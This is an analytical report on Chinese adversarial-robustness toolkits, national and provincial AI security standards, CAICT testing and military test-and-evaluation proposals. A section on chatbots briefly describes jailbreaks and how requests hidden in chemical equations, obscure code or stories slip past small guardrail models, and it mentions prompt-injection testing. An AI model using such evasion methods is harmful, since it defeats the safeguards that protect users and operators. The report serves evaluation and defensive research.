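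The standard test uses 5,000 ImageNet images and allows each pixel value to change by at most 4/255, or about 1.6% of its range. It uses AutoAttack, which combines three white-box attacks with one that only queries the model. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, a rule the Tsinghua benchmark lacked.

Users get the model's accuracy with and without the attack, and its results on seven sets of unusual images, such as sketches and blurred photographs. They can also map the image regions the model relies on and how close an image is to the point where the model would change its label.

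All the networks in this table had some form of adversarial training. Mao and colleagues published the two accuracy figures, and the attack success rate follows from them. That rate is approximate because they measured clean accuracy on 50,000 images and accuracy under attack on 5,000.

| Network | Trained with | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
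| Swin-B | EasyRobust | 75.05% | 47.42% | 36.8% |
| ResNet-101 | EasyRobust | 69.51% | 41.04% | 41.0% |
| ViT-S/16 | EasyRobust | 66.43% | 39.20% | 41.0% |
| SEResNet-101 | EasyRobust | 71.11% | 37.18% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Robustness, another library | 64.02% | 34.96% | 45.4% |
| ResNet-50 | EasyRobust | 65.10% | 34.90% | 46.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Free-AT, a faster method | 59.96% | 28.58% | 52.3% |
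| VGG-13 | EasyRobust | 49.14% | 23.08% | 53.0% |

The choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of toolkit. With the same ResNet-50, EasyRobust and the rival library Robustness score the same under attack, and EasyRobust scores about one point higher on clean images. Swin-B, a transformer, scores more than 12 points higher than both ResNet-50 models under attack. The five most robust models in the full results are all transformers, two of them trained by other groups.

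SEResNet-101 is a ResNet-101 with an extra component that usually improves recognition. It is 1.6 points more accurate than the plain version on clean images but almost four points less accurate under attack, so a developer who compared the two only on clean images would choose the less robust model.

With 5,000 images, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the 0.66-point difference between Swin-B and the smaller Swin-S could be due to chance. The scores also can't be compared with the Tsinghua results for ImageNet, which used a perturbation budget four times as large (16/255).

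The usual measure of robustness to blur, noise and bad weather is mean corruption error, where lower is better. Mao and colleagues mention a large model with an error of 31.4 in their introduction, but in their results they leave that model out and report 45.59, for a different model, as the toolkit's best, so 45.59 is the better-supported figure.

EasyRobust's omissions matter more for military uses. It handles neither object detectors nor adversarial patches, and Mao and colleagues say they had not yet included a public dataset of transfer attacks. A high score is therefore not direct evidence that a model resists camouflage designed on a substitute detector.

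The toolkit is also older than the paper's date suggests. The paper came out in March 2025 but treats research from 2023 conferences as the latest. A Chinese code-sharing site has a copy of the *EasyRobust* training code that was last changed in about 2023. Its installation command points to the Tsinghua group's ARES repository, so the two projects evidently shared code. It is unclear whether Alibaba still updates its own version.

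### Huawei's and Baidu's toolkits

Huawei's toolkit, *MindArmour*, has a wider range of functions. Its README lists three modules in version 2.0. One generates adversarial examples, detects them, strengthens the model and evaluates the result. Another does fuzz testing, a software engineering technique that feeds a program large numbers of mutated inputs until some cause a failure. The third tests how much private training data a model reveals.

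Huawei now calls the toolkit MindSpore Armour, after MindSpore, its framework for building neural networks. The MindSpore documentation lists white-box and black-box attacks, adversarial training, and a check for data drift, which is a gradual change in a deployed model's inputs. The drift check would be useful for a military recognizer, since the terrain, season or enemy equipment may differ from the training images. But it doesn't measure adversarial robustness, because drift happens without an attacker.

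These functions let a developer evaluate a model, but the documents contain no scores comparable to EasyRobust's. It is also unclear how actively Huawei maintains the toolkit. Baidu's AdvBox is another free toolbox for generating adversarial examples.

### One classifier through a test

To use EasyRobust on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without any defense, a developer loads the whole model, including its internal parameters, so the toolkit can compute gradients and run white-box attacks. A testing service that received only a web address for the model could only send it images and read its answers. How the developer provides the model therefore determines part of the threat model before anyone chooses an attack.

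The developer then accepts the default settings, under which any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker and no pixel value may change by more than 4/255. The network classifies about 75% of clean images correctly. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy will be close to zero, as it was for the undefended networks in the university benchmarks.

The usual remedy is adversarial training, which turns the attack formula into part of the training:

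$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The inner part searches for the most harmful change $\delta_i$ to each training image within the budget $\varepsilon$. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered images. Because the model changes during training, the program must keep generating new adversarial examples. Mao and colleagues trained for 90 passes through the ImageNet training set on eight graphics processors.

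The developer then repeats the test. If the retrained network performs like the one in the table, it correctly labels about 651 of every 1,000 clean images and 349 of every 1,000 attacked images. Retraining would have lowered accuracy on clean images by about ten percentage points and raised accuracy under attack by about 35.

For this second test, the toolkit has to make new adversarial examples against the retrained network, because reusing the old ones would be a transfer attack.

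### Choices that change the verdict

EasyRobust doesn't set a passing score. The retrained network would pass if a buyer required 30% accuracy under attack and fail if the buyer required 40%. Someone has to set the threshold by judging how serious an error would be, and it would be very different for a photo-sorting app and a missile seeker.

A developer can also make a model pass by halving the perturbation budget, replacing AutoAttack with the one-step FGSM, or reporting only black-box results.

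The choice of test images can also raise or lower a model's score. One EasyRobust method, SIN, scores 59.37% on a set of ImageNet pictures redrawn in the style of paintings, while the toolkit's next-best method scores 24.84%. Mao and colleagues explain that SIN's training images were restyled in the same way and overlap with the test images. The ResNet-50 models in the results score between 1% and 5% on ImageNet-A, mostly because it consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

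AutoAttack leaves less room for such choices because its components and scoring rule are fixed. But it is not adaptive, so a defense that hides the gradient could still defeat its three white-box attacks. Its fourth attack uses only queries, not gradients, so it would catch some of these cases.

### From images to chatbots and agents

In 2025, Tencent and the security company NSFOCUS were offering automated attacks on large language models. In a jailbreak, for example, the attacker words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse, whereas earlier attacks aimed to make a model output a wrong label.

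Tencent's *Time for an AI Health Check?* introduces A.I.G (AI-Infra-Guard), a free platform with three kinds of test. NSFOCUS (2025) describes a similar assessment in its product AI-Scan. IT168's *Agent如何跑得稳、管得住？* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the security company Ruishu (瑞数信息) was offering AITM, which checks agents and their add-on "skills" before a business installs them. Ruishu is unrelated to RealAI, though their Chinese names are similar.

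| Test | What the user supplies | What the software does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.I.G, jailbreaks | A connection to the model and a choice of test set | Sends hundreds or thousands of attack prompts | A safety score and the text of each successful jailbreak |
| A.I.G, infrastructure | A network address | Identifies the software components and looks up their known flaws | A list of flaws and suggested fixes |
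| A.I.G, tool connections | Source code or a link | Uses an AI agent to look for nine kinds of risk | The faulty lines of code, with an explanation |
| AI-Scan | A choice of attack template | Runs seven types of test | An assessment report |
| AITM | An agent or skill | Checks its code, behavior and instructions, and runs it in isolation | A risk level; high-risk items go to a person for approval |

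Only some of what these toolkits measure is adversarial robustness. An infrastructure scan finds outdated software, and a system could pass it even if every jailbreak works on its model. NSFOCUS lists hallucination, in which a model makes things up, first among its seven types of adversarial attack. But models also hallucinate when answering ordinary questions, so a high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is easy to attack.

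A jailbreak score is also harder to interpret than robust accuracy. Every ImageNet picture has a correct label, but a person or another model has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and a lenient judge produces a better score. There is no obvious perturbation budget, because an attacker may write anything. The score also depends on the number of attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that resists each one 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100, so a high single-attempt score doesn't show that the model would withstand repeated attacks.

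RealAI has built a "red-team model" that attacks mainstream large models, according to *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* (2026), a short profile in the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报). It also sells guardrails, which are meant to keep a model's output within the rules. Because RealAI sells both the test and the remedy, it has a commercial reason to find problems that its guardrails can fix. The profile gives no figures for how many attacks the guardrails stop.

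Tencent is skeptical of guardrails. It compares them to a primary-school pupil supervising a doctoral student, because they are usually small models that are less capable than the ones they monitor. An attacker can use chemical equations, an obscure programming language or a story to hide a request in a form that the guardrail misses but the larger model can interpret. A.I.G does not fix this weakness, but Tencent's explanation promotes testing, which is what A.I.G does.

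A.I.G is still being updated. A mid-2026 copy of Tencent's project page lists scans for agents and their skills in addition to the three tests above. By November 2026, release 4.5.0 covered 130 AI components and had 1,888 rules for finding flaws, according to *AI-Infra-Guard*, an entry in AppSec Santa's directory of security tools. The platform has no login by default, so users should not put it on the open internet.

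Research institutes have followed the same trend. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) reports that a Beijing AI institute released a security platform for large models in May 2026 with partners that include Beihang. 经济参考报's *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026) reports that discussion at a conference that July was about shifting focus from what an AI outputs to what it does. Du Yuejin of Zhejiang University argued there that an agent depends on its model, data, tools, permissions and work processes, and that a fault in any of them can cause a chain of further faults. Industry experts quoted in the article no longer consider a single test before release sufficient.

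A jailbreak test can't measure the weaknesses of a weapon seeker that classifies radar images, because the seeker doesn't take text prompts. The newer products would suit a program that summarizes reports or drafts plans for a headquarters, but developers of military image recognizers may have to rely on older toolkits or build their own.

### Evidence of military customers

None of these documents records a sale to the PLA or a defense company. The closest is a June 2024 TMTPost report, *China’s RealAI Launches World’s First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*, in which RealAI's chief executive, Tian Tian, said the company had served more than 100 clients in government, finance and other sectors. "Government" could include security agencies, but Tian named no clients.

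A brief search also found no military customers for RealAI, but it did not cover procurement notices or the other companies' customers, so such sales may exist. For now, RealAI stays in the loosest grade of defense link, civilian work that the military could use. Its origins at Tsinghua connect it to a university group with a military AI project, but that project belonged to the university and does not show that RealAI has a military contract.

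The companies describe their purpose in civilian terms. RealAI wants to provide the security infrastructure for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI. Mao and colleagues wrote EasyRobust for industry and academic research, and Tencent presents A.I.G as a way for businesses to find weaknesses before attackers do.

A Defense One analysis places tools from Tencent, RealAI and the security company Qi'anxin within a Chinese effort to defeat enemy AI. Although the companies market these tools as defensive, the analysis argues that they also build skill in attacking an opponent's algorithms. This is the analyst's inference, and the article cites no purchase or military user for any of the three.

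Robustness toolkits can partly help an attacker, because a program that finds a model's weakness for its owner would also find it for an enemy, and engineers who run such tests learn how to attack. But an army would still need a good substitute for the enemy's model and a way to get the altered input to the enemy's sensor. These toolkits provide neither. Much of the attack code is also public worldwide, so Chinese companies are not giving the PLA a capability that others lack. Mao and colleagues compare EasyRobust with nine other open toolkits, including Western ones such as CleverHans and Foolbox.

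Procurement records would not show all military use of these toolkits. EasyRobust and A.I.G are free under the Apache 2.0 license, so a PLA laboratory could download either one without signing a contract or telling the company that released it.

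## National standards and third-party testing services

The toolkits leave users to decide what counts as a pass. A standard could define a pass by fixing the attacks, the perturbation budget and the required score. China has two civilian national standards relevant to attacks on machine-learning models, but neither appears to define one. The most detailed public test procedure is in a provincial association's standard, and an institute of a defense electronics company led the work on it.

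### The national standards

GB/T 42888-2023, *Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms*, is the national standard closest to this report's subject. China's market regulator (SAMR) and standardization administration (SAC) issued it on August 6, 2023, and it took effect on March 1, 2024. A vendor's catalog still listed it as valid in December 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so compliance is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

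The standard is meant to help developers assess their own algorithms, and regulators may use it as a reference. It sets security requirements and assessment methods for machine-learning technology and the services that use it, then describes the assessment process, from preparation to a written report. Judging by its contents list, attacks on recognition systems are a small part of it. The chapter on technology is about seven pages long, while two annexes on content-recommendation services total 15. Neither the scope nor the contents list mentions particular attacks or a pass mark.

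*Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (2021), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, appears to be the first draft of the standard. It lists Dong Yinpeng and Su Hang, almost certainly the members of the Tsinghua benchmark group with the same names, and includes RealAI as a drafting organization. The final version lists RealAI again, along with Beihang and the 15th Research Institute of the China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), the state defense electronics company. The people who build robustness tests therefore helped write the standard, as did Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and other companies whose models it covers.

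GB/T 45225-2025, on evaluating deep-learning algorithms, focuses more on a model's performance, reliability and explainability. It must have been published by April 2025, because drafters in Sichuan were citing it then. Clause 3.5 defines adversarial examples, and clause 4.8 includes two security indicators: how closely an attacker can copy the model, and how many queries a successful attack needs.

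CESA, an electronics industry association, published its standard *Quality elements and testing methods of machine learning model and system* in 2019, four years before GB/T 42888.

More recent national standards concentrate on generative AI. SAMR and SAC's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (GB/T 45288.2-2025) sets metrics for how well large models understand and generate content. Their *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (GB/T 45654-2025), in force since November 1, 2025, covers training data, models and security measures, and its annex on risks deals with training data and generated content. In January 2026, TC260 circulated a draft guide to the security of AI applications for comment, with the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) first among the drafters.

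TC260 had 43 AI security standards planned or in progress, according to *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024), a survey by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The committee's draft plan for these standards includes model and algorithm security as one of three risks built into AI systems (SESEC, 2025).

### A defense institute's test procedure

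The most detailed procedure is T/CSAS 0030-2025, *Assessment specification for security of artificial intelligence algorithms*. The Sichuan cyberspace security association (四川省网络空间安全协会) published it on November 28, 2025, and it took effect a month later. CETC's 30th Research Institute proposed it in August 2024 and led the drafting. According to the drafting notes, the drafting group followed the structure and assessment process of GB/T 42888 and added more detailed tests for deep learning and large models.

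The standard sorts algorithms into four security levels. The highest, "strict", is for national security, military use and other settings that need very high assurance. For recognizers and other algorithms that classify their input, it gives these thresholds:

| Indicator | Basic | Standard | Enhanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Over 30% | 30% or less | 10% or less | 5% or less |
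| Success in copying the model | Over 30% | 30% or less | 10% or less | 5% or less |
| Average queries per successful attack | Under 5 | 5 or more | 10 or more | 30 or more |

These are only examples. The parties are supposed to set their own thresholds for each application, from the user's needs or expert knowledge.

In the white-box test, the tester makes adversarial examples from the gradient of the loss function that the developers used in training, runs the model on them and calculates the indicators. In the black-box test, the tester makes the examples by querying the model or by using rules of thumb. Neither procedure includes transfer attacks, although the copying indicator measures something related, since a good copy of a model would be a good substitute on which to develop such attacks.

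Some of the requirements would have improved several of the experiments above. Testers have to keep test data separate from training data, run both white-box and black-box attacks, and maintain a library of attacks, updating it as new ones appear. But the rules for updating a classifier cover only signatures, version control and records. They do not require a new attack test, whereas a generative model needs a full test before each update. A developer could therefore retrain a recognizer on new imagery and put it back into service, relying on its old test score.

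The definition of an adversarial example is a more serious problem for military use. It covers changes that people can hardly notice, and a note excludes obvious tampering, such as replacing the input outright. On a strict reading, bold camouflage on a car or foil stickers on its hood would fall outside the test. The definition is marked as a modified version of the one in the national standard GB/T 45225, so the exclusion may not come from that standard.

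### What the thresholds would let through

The standard sets no perturbation budget, names no attack algorithm and fixes no number of steps. The one-step FGSM would satisfy the white-box procedure.

The published Tsinghua results show how much this matters. The table below turns some of the CIFAR-10 accuracy figures into attack success rates, counted over the images that the model had right before the attack, and applies the Sichuan thresholds. The budget is 8/255 throughout:

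| Model | Attack | Attack success rate | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | BIM, white-box | 100% | Basic |
| No defense | BIM, transfer | 24.1% | Standard |
| TRADES | BIM, white-box | 33.1% | Basic |
| TRADES | FGSM, white-box | 28.3% | Standard |
| RSE (random noise) | BIM, white-box | 72.7% | Basic |
| RSE (random noise) | NES, queries | 7.4% | Enhanced |

RSE moves up two levels when the tester switches from BIM to NES. The standard requires both kinds of test but has no rule for which result decides the level, so a developer could follow the procedure and report the better result.

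Under a strong attack, however, the upper levels may be out of reach. AutoAttack had a 36.8% success rate against Alibaba's Swin-B network at half this budget, which is still "basic". The missile-systems institute in Shanghai reported a 9.2% attack success rate against its three-layer defense of range profiles, which would earn "enhanced", one level below that meant for military systems.

The attack success rate has the same ambiguity as in the academic studies. The Sichuan formula divides successful attacks by all attacked samples, but it does not specify whether an image the model already misclassified before the attack counts as a success. Suppose a recognizer mislabels 3% of clean images and an attack causes errors on another 3%. The recognizer would be rated "strict" if only the new errors count and "enhanced" if all the errors count.

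The query threshold is far too low for image classifiers. In the Tsinghua tests, the NES attack needed at least 200 queries for each success, so even the undefended network, which NES fooled on every image, would be rated "strict" on this indicator.

The copying indicator fails in the opposite direction. The standard describes it as the difference in performance between the original model and an attacker's copy, but its formula is the share of inputs on which the two agree:

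$$\text{MSD} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \delta(x)$$

Here $D$ is the test set, and $\delta(x)$ is 1 if both models give the same answer for input $x$ and 0 if they don't. Two networks that each recognize 99% of MSTAR's radar images must agree on at least 98% of them, even if they were developed independently. Both would be rated "basic", and a more accurate recognizer generally scores worse. A useful version would measure how much an attacker gains from access to the model, compared with training a substitute independently.

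The last step combines the indicators into a weighted average. In the standard's worked example, which scores a text generator, a copying rate of 5% earns 95 points, and an overall score of 75 or more is "strict". If testers converted attack success rates in the same way, a recognizer with a rate of 40% would get 60 points, which is "enhanced" on the overall scale, even though the table of thresholds classes a 40% rate as "basic". Averaging can also hide a bad result on one indicator behind a good one on another, much as DeepSec's average over attacks did.

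The parties could close almost all of these gaps by agreeing beforehand on the budget, the attacks and the scoring rule. A buyer who asks only for a "strict"-level certificate would learn very little about the recognizer.

### Who tests and what they record

The Sichuan standard requires assessors to have relevant skills and experience, but it doesn't require an accredited laboratory. In its worked example, members of the development team assess the model during development, and an outside body assesses it before release. Five experts set the weights for that example in three rounds of scoring.

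The record-keeping requirements are more demanding. Assessors have to log inputs and outputs, the model's configuration, the parameter settings and the results. Their report must explain the choice of method and tools, support each finding with data, grade the risks, recommend repairs and attach the test data. A second laboratory could use such a report to repeat the test and notice if the first had used only FGSM, which it could not do from the final level alone.

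CESI's role in the documents above is mainly drafting. Beijing CESI Technology, evidently its company, is listed first among the drafters of GB/T 42888, and two CESI employees co-wrote Beihang's 23-metric framework. A limited search did not cover the testing services that CESI and the China Software Testing Center sell, so either could have a test for image recognizers.

### CAICT's assessments

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs the best-documented testing program. In April 2024 it launched an AI safety benchmark with an industry alliance that helps it recruit companies. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, compared three Chinese safety evaluations and found that only CAICT's had regular updates.

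In July 2025, CAICT published results for 15 models that write code, according to Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (ChinAI, 2026). Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Most of the results are anonymous, so buyers can't use them to choose a model.

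Some of CAICT's other tests do involve deliberate attacks. Its first round in 2024 included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. CAICT later reported that the rate of harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it to misbehave. This is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 25% to 75% are both increases of 200%.

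Other updates do not involve attackers. The one for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. CAICT's own governance report of January 2026 puts the rates at over 10% for language models and over 30% for multimodal models, which also handle images or sound. A multimodal model that describes a photograph wrongly has made a perception error, but nobody altered the photograph to cause it.

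For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register models and products for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The round has five categories:

| Category | One of the tests |
|---|---|
| Internal security of AI | Security of models that write code |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models |
| AI applications | Security of AI smartphones |
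| AI used for security | Automated tests with AI agents |
| AI infrastructure | How independently AI writes code |

None of these tests measures robust accuracy or covers adversarial patches or attacks on radar and thermal classifiers. The table shows only the tests Ding selected, so the full program could include such a test. The alliance's benchmark does use images, in image-to-text and text-to-image tests, but these check content safety, data security and ethics, not whether a model identifies objects correctly.

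In its governance report, CAICT describes the means of identifying and testing AI risks as seriously inadequate and notes that the industry has no authoritative common system for testing large models. Methods, datasets and indicators differ between organizations, so their results are hard to compare. CAICT also notes that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and a US framework from NIST both require organizations to identify and assess risks, but that developers struggle to put such abstract requirements into practice. A CAICT certificate is therefore evidence that a product went through CAICT's tests on a certain date, not that it meets a level of safety on which Chinese experts agree.

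### Whether any of this binds weapons

The civilian standards have the most legal force where a regulation relies on them. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services that provide content to the public. Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, and SESEC lists GB/T 42888 among the standards that support this requirement. SESEC expects such standards to become mandatory. Even then, the requirement would cover a public chatbot but not a missile seeker, which has no public users.

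Civilian institutions produce the standards. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the cyberspace authorities and other civilian agencies produced the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which governs how China drafts its AI standards. Military standards, which carry the prefix GJB, are a separate system. China's Standardization Law leaves the rules for them to the State Council and the Central Military Commission.

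The Sichuan standard is the best evidence of a link between the civilian standards and military AI testing. An institute of the defense company CETC led the work, and the standard lists both national standards as references needed to apply it and assigns military algorithms to the top level. This shows that engineers in the defense industry know the civilian standards and consider them a suitable basis for testing military AI. The standard does not bind the PLA, because it is voluntary and comes from a provincial association. Its drafting notes justify it by the needs of the digital economy and by civilian laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and mention no weapon or military customer. CETC may have written it mainly for its civilian security business.

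The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (CICC), which co-hosted the "Huiyan Action" algorithm contest with NUDT, has also started to publish standards. It published *Technical requirements for reliability of complex intelligent systems* in September 2025 and *Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems* in November. Because CICC specializes in command and control, its standards are more likely than CAICT's tests to reach military developers. Reliability usually means working without failure under stated conditions, and testability means that engineers can find faults easily. But a recognizer could have both and still be easy to deceive. It is unclear whether either document covers adversarial attacks or cites the national standards.

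No public document found so far makes a civilian robustness standard compulsory for Chinese military equipment. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the search did not cover GJB standards or accredited defense laboratories, and many military standards are not public. A military buyer could also make GB/T 42888 or the Sichuan standard binding on a single supplier by writing it into a contract. The buyer would still have to specify the attacks, their budget and the pass mark, for which defense authors have made their own proposals.

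## Robustness in Chinese writing on weapon test and evaluation

A military buyer can test a recognizer's robustness during development, when faults are cheap to fix, and at acceptance, when the result helps decide whether the weapon enters service. Checks in service also matter because engineers retrain models and enemies develop new countermeasures. Chinese defense authors have proposed methods and measures for such tests in journals and conference papers, but no public document found so far shows that a weapon program has to follow any of them.

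### What the NUDT review recommends

The most detailed proposal is the 2022 review by Li and colleagues at NUDT. Its examples are civilian, but three of the four authors list test and evaluation among their research fields, and one of the three also lists defense acquisition.

Li and colleagues sort their 35 measures into four grades. Fourteen are in the top grade, including the size of the change an attack needs, the number of queries it takes, and curves of accuracy against perturbation budget. Robust accuracy is in the second grade because they think a single figure has to be combined with others. Clean accuracy is in the lowest grade, which is for measures that do not reflect robustness but that a tester still needs for a valid result.

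The grades are not weights, and Li and colleagues give no formula for combining the measures. They also set no pass mark and don't tie the tests to a stage of a weapon's life cycle. They name four measures as a possible selection: clean accuracy, the model's average confidence in the correct label under attack, the area under a curve of attack success against budget, and the empirical boundary distance used in Beihang's framework.

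The last three metrics could each mislead a weapons buyer. Li and colleagues define the confidence figure to cover only the attacked images that the model still labels correctly. A model that gets 5 of 100 attacked images right with an average confidence of 95% would therefore score higher than one that gets 60 right with an average of 80%. In Beihang's ImageNet results, the model with the largest boundary distance almost always failed under attack.

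The area under the curve depends on the range of budgets the tester chooses. For the made-up defenses A and B compared earlier, with straight lines between the points, the average attack success rate from 0 to 4/255 is 17.8% for A and 18.1% for B. From 0 to 8/255, it is 38.4% for A and 32.8% for B. If the buyer lets the developer set the range, the developer can choose one that favors its own defense.

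Li and colleagues also give three rules for a valid evaluation, drawing on a 2019 guide by Carlini and others:

- Testers should use attacks that suit the model and vary all their settings, because an attack with default settings, or one designed for a different kind of model, is weak evidence.
- The model must stay accurate on ordinary images. Li and colleagues consider it unacceptable to gain robustness by giving up clean accuracy.
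- Testers should choose between worst-case and average results according to the need, and report the variance if they use averages.

The second rule is hard to reconcile with adversarial training, which lowered the clean accuracy of the ResNet-50 in the toolkit example by about ten points and raised its accuracy under attack by about 35. If all errors are equally bad, the retrained network gives more correct answers once more than about 22% of the images are under attack. A photo-sorting app will never face that many attacks, but a missile seeker approaching a camouflaged target might face one in every frame. A strict reading of the rule would reject the retrained network even though it is better for the missile.

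Li and colleagues also call a test meaningless if the changes are large enough for a person to tell the altered image from the original. That criterion makes sense for photographs on a website, but in weapon testing it would exclude most of the painted patterns and foil stickers described above, much as the definition in the Sichuan standard does.

### Other proposals

*AI-Assisted Security Testing Techniques for Intelligent Systems* (2024) is by Chen, Li and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science's Institute of Systems Engineering. It proposes using AI to find security flaws in deep-learning systems and concentrates on two steps, building a test benchmark and generating test cases. Generating test cases is useful because any fixed set of attacks goes out of date. The abstract mentions economic and social uses, not weapons, but the Academy's Defense Innovation Institute publishes the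 journal. Most of the team behind the FCA car camouflage worked at that institute, so the Academy is working on both attacks and tests.

The proposal most closely tied to weapons is for air combat. In *Generalization and Robustness Evaluation Method for Target Classification* (2025), Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that there is no good method for evaluating the reliability of target classifiers. They propose judging a classifier's credibility from its data, algorithm and platform, using both black-box and white-box models. They evaluate separately how well it generalizes to new data and how robust it is, then advise on whether the algorithm is usable. The Harbin Institute of Technology, another of the Seven Sons, lists the paper in its research database.

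Such advice would be most useful at the acceptance stage, but the abstract does not mention deliberate attacks, so "robustness" there may mean tolerance of noise.

Liu, Sun and colleagues at Beihang (2024) present a single-pixel attack in *A Method for Robustness Testing of Intelligent Classification Models*. The attack uses the model's scores and partial knowledge of the model. They say some existing attacks of this type are inefficient and hard to interpret. They presented the work at a conference on reliability, maintenance and safety, so some reliability engineers evidently see adversarial examples as part of their job. The abstract shows no military link beyond the university's own.

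The PLA Army Research Institute has also proposed a framework for assessing how vulnerable various PLA AI systems are, according to Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. The title of the paper they cite mentions only the evaluation of defenses against backdoors, and a model without a backdoor can still fail against camouflage.

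Papers in command-and-control journals cover the setting where robustness tests would take place. Wang and colleagues cite two, both published in *Command Information Systems and Technology* in 2025. One covers the design of a platform for combining equipment test data from different sources, and the other covers the evaluation of a whole combat system using a model of confrontation across several domains. Neither title mentions attacks on an AI model. The search for papers in test-and-evaluation and ordnance journals was brief, so more specific proposals may well exist.

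The table compares the four main proposals. The stages are inferred from what each method does, because the authors do not name one.

| Proposal | Stage it suits best | Measures | Weights or pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Development and acceptance | 35, in four grades | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Development, and retests after updates | None in the abstract | None in the abstract |
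| Yang and colleagues | Acceptance | Generalization and robustness | None in the abstract |
| Liu and colleagues | Development | Response to a one-pixel change | None in the abstract |

A related civilian draft, the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical specifications for security analysis of intelligent perception for unmanned platforms* (2025), was still open for comment.

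### A qualification rule with 300 trials

None of these proposals contains a complete rule, but one could work as follows. Suppose a buyer wants a recognizer to fail in less than 1% of attacks. The tester draws 300 attacks at random from an agreed library, applies each to a different picture of a target, and rejects the recognizer if any attack succeeds. The tester also runs each picture without the attack, to avoid counting ordinary errors as successful attacks.

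If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of no failure in 300 trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

A recognizer that passes therefore has a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit.

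The rule is hard on good recognizers. One that fails in only 0.5% of attacks meets the requirement but would probably fail the test. A buyer can reduce this problem by running more trials and allowing a few failures:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a recognizer with a 0.5% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |

Some of the best published results fall far short of this standard. The Shanghai missile institute's defended classifier, with a 9.2% failure rate, would fail about 28 times in 300 trials.

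A developer could get around the rule by repeating the test until the recognizer passes, so the buyer has to count every attempt. A recognizer with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 pictures show only ten camouflage patterns, with 30 pictures of each, and each pattern tends to work either every time or never. The tester has then run closer to ten trials than 300, and ten trials without a failure give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

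### An opponent who picks the attack

Even a perfectly run test supports the 1% figure only for attacks drawn in the same way as in the test. Let $q_a$ be the share of attack $a$ in the tester's draw, and $f_a$ the chance that this attack succeeds. The test measures the average

$$p = \sum_a q_a f_a,$$

but an opponent who knows the best attack achieves $\max_a f_a$. If $p$ is at most 1%, then $f_a$ can be at most $0.01/q_a$. An attack that makes up 10% of the draws can succeed at most 10% of the time. For an attack that makes up 1% of the draws or less, the limit is 100%, so the test excludes nothing.

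A pattern that always fools the recognizer might make up only one in 1,000 of the attacks in the library. A test that draws 300 attacks would then have a 74% chance of missing it. If no other attack in the library works, the recognizer's failure rate as the test defines it is 0.1%. The buyer would have good reason to be satisfied with that rate, but an enemy who painted the pattern on every vehicle would fool the recognizer every time.

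The same arithmetic applies to an enemy searching for such a pattern. If each new design has a 1% chance of working, an enemy who tries 300 designs on an exact copy of the recognizer has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. Anyone who can practice on a recognizer that just meets the buyer's limit can therefore defeat it easily. An enemy without a copy would have to practice on a substitute, with less certain results.

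The test result also becomes less useful over time, because retraining changes which attacks work and an enemy who sees the weapon in use can design attacks against it. A rule for in-service checks would need to require a new test after either event.

### What the authors offer in reply

As part of the answer, Li and colleagues' review describes a more thorough search, which attacks a model with many combinations of settings and keeps only the lowest accuracy at each budget. The result is a worst case instead of an average, but it covers only the attacks the tester thought of.

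Mathematical proof can, within limits, cover input changes that attacks have not tested. For Li and colleagues, the key quantity is the smallest change that makes a model fail. Testers cannot compute it exactly, but they can bound it. A successful attack gives an upper bound, and some methods prove a lower bound, below which no change can alter the label.

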